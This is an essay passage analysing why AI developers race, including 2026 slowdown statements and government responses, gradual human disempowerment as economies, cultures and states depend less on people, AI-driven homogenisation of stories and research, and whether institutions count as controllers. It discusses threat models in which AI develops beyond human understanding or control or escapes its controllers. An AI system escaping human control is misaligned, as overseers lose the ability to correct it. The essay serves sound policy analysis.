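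Good intentions solve the problem in the second column, where slowing down is better whatever the rival does. In the third column, racing is better again because each developer fears what the other would do with the lead. Both care as much about a disaster as the developers in the second column, and both would much prefer a joint slowdown. Racing would still be better if one of them were replaced by someone equally conscientious and equally suspicious.

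A government could change this by fining any developer that races. In the third column, the fine would have to exceed 34 points, the difference between 24 and −10. If inspectors caught only half of the developers that raced, it would have to exceed 68. An agreement to slow down therefore depends on how easily outsiders can see what a developer is doing.

### The calls to slow down

Many people who build AI describe their situation in much the same way. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and develop faster than people could understand or control it, but wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause or a slower pace, though they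 didn't ask for a pause itself. Axios explicitly compared the situation to one from game theory in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge would be useful if each developer were willing to slow down once it knew the others would. In the first and third columns of the table it isn't enough, because a developer that expects its rival to slow down has even more to gain by racing.

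In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) went further and said that companies must slow down how fast they make models more capable. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. In the game, evaluators would make it harder to race in secret, which is why Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment.

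Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would protect users from unsafe products, but the companies would keep racing internally.

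In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may have a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, which is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger. By November, thezvi was complaining that the companies had let evaluators in but withheld some of what an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

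Companies also can't easily agree to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law forbids many agreements between rivals. The same laws help prevent the concentrations of power described earlier.

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He regards AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). So the government that could fine American developers is playing a similar game with another government, and each seems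 to think in terms of the third column. Amodei partly shares this view. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House accord of late September provides for outside auditors. Neither agreement fines anyone for racing. In November's elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. But by early December, lawmakers had still not agreed on the main ideas for a law, according to the Associated Press'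 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The best reply to the argument from competition is that governments have overcome such pressures before. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive. Slowing AI would probably be harder, because chemical companies could sell substitutes and there is no obvious substitute for being first in AI. Still, the Protocol shows that governments can overcome competitive pressure. It also shows that the solution may be better rules rather than better controllers, since it didn't require chemical companies to have better motives.

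### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that, unlike a race, has no identifiable participants who could agree to stop. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to keep going. If AI gradually takes over what people contribute, these systems may stop serving people, even if nobody attempts a coup and no AI system rebels.

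People influence what firms produce by working and by spending their wages. If AI does most of the work, more of the spending may come from firms buying chips, electricity and land for their AI systems. A farmer who can earn more by leasing his field for a data centre than by growing wheat can do so without wishing any harm to people who eat bread. But if enough farmers do the same, bread becomes expensive while fewer people have wages to buy it.

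Until now, culture such as songs, religions and political ideas has survived only if people remembered it and passed it on, so ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to have trouble spreading. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and summarise them for other AI systems. Ideas could then spread because AI systems keep passing them on or because they hold people's attention, and whether they are good for anyone would matter less.

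The state also depends on people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could lose their influence over it even if no leader replaces them with AI to seize power. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government might give more attention to those companies and less to its citizens, as some governments that depend on oil revenue do.

People often use their influence in one of these areas to protect themselves in another. Workers with little bargaining power, for example, can vote for higher taxes on profits. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this will fail if people lose influence in all three areas at once. Rich AI companies could pay for lobbying and for media that make the change seem natural, and a government that depended on their taxes would be reluctant to resist. At each step, a manager or minister could honestly say that using more AI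 was the sensible choice.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. He argued that people with obedient, very capable assistants could ask where things were heading and how to prevent a bad outcome. He was more worried about people deliberately seizing power. His objection is strong where someone only needs good advice, but weaker where people already know what is happening and no one gains by stopping alone. For example, the farmer's assistant might explain the whole problem to him and still correctly tell him that he is better off leasing his field.

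The comparison with oil also gives some reason for hope. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. Democratic governments also still respond to people's worries about AI to some extent. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. But Kulveit and colleagues predict what will happen once governments need people much less than they do now, so one election can't refute their prediction.

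### Better individually, more alike together

We have some evidence that AI can help each person who uses it and still have a worse effect on the group. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some wrote without help, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the last group's stories as about 8 per cent more novel than those written without help, and less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better while the stories as a whole become less varied.

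The writers all got their ideas from one model, so a mix of models might have produced more variety. But a far larger study suggests the pattern isn't limited to short stories. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million research papers in a 2026 study in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with an almost 5 per cent smaller range of topics. These are correlations, and scientists may have turned to AI because they already worked on popular subjects with plenty of data. The study also counted methods much older than language models as AI.

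To see why similarity matters, suppose 20 laboratories are looking for a treatment. Working alone, they try 20 different approaches, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. An AI system then suggests better approaches, each with a 15 per cent chance, so every laboratory is right to think that its own prospects have improved by half. But if the system suggests the same approach to every laboratory, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of a treatment falls to 15 per cent. If it suggests five different approaches, the chance is 56 per cent.

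A well-meaning developer could easily miss this. It might test whether its system helps each user and find that it does. Discovering the problem requires comparing the answers that different users receive, which individual users usually can't do. Once the developer knows, it can often address the problem, for example by giving different laboratories different suggestions. But each laboratory would want the most promising approach for itself, and might switch to a competitor that offered it.

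### Are institutions controllers too?

A defender of the claim that controllers determine AI's effects could reply that parliaments, courts and research councils are controllers too. On this view, if the economy stops serving people, governments should have taxed it differently, and if research becomes too narrow, the councils should have funded more unusual projects. Both problems would still result from bad choices by people in control.

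This is sometimes right. A parliament that can ban an AI system clearly controls it in the sense used here, so a law that fined developers for racing would be a controller's decision. In such cases the defender can name an institution, what it could have done and what difference that would have made. Researchers could then check the claim, for example by comparing countries that passed such a law with similar countries that didn't.

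But the defender can't always name such an institution. No one decides how similar the world's stories are, or how much of its spending comes from firms' purchases for their AI systems. The defender can still say, whatever happens, that humanity was in control because it could have responded differently, if only by never building the system. Even if AI escapes everyone's control, the defender can say that its controllers chose badly by letting it escape.

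By this reasoning, people also determine the effects of earthquakes, because they decide where to build and how strong to make the walls. Their decisions do affect how many people die, but so does the earthquake itself. If the defender counts every possible human response as control, every outcome would fit the claim, so none could be evidence for or against it.
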